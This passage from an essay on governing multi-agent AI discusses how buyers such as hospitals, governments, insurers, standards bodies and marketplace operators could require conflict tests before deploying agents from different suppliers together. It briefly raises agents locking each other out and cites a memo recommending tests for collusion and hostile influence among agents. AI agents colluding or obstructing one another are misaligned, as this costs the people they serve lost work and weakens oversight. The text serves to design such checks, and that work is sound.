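Those customers could ask for conflict tests themselves. A hospital might plan to let a scheduling agent from one supplier and a purchasing agent from another use the same records. It knows which agents will interact, so it could put both in a copy of its own system, give them conflicting requests and refuse to buy them if they lock each other out. The model's developer can't easily run this test, because it doesn't know which other agents its customers will choose. The hospital would also have good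 reason to care about losing a day's work, which no safety framework covers.

The main obstacle is that few hospitals have the staff to design such a test or the bargaining power to insist on one. A government that buys for many institutions would have both. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, published in September 2026, summarises a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The memo recommends tests for conflict, collusion and hostile influence, and proposes procurement standards, insurance and liability rules as incentives for companies to behave responsibly. An insurer could charge less for agents that had passed a test together, but it would first need claims records to set the discount.

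Technical standards could save each buyer from having to invent its own test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends that trials in controlled environments examine how several agents interact as well as how one agent responds. A companion to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deploying AI. Neither document requires anyone to run a test, and standards bodies can take years to agree on details that AI developers make obsolete in months.

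Tewolde would shift much of the effort from the agents to the rules of the marketplaces where they meet. A marketplace's operator can adopt such rules without waiting for developers, but can't use them to settle a dispute on a server it doesn't control. Advocates who take this route would therefore still want developers to test their own models.
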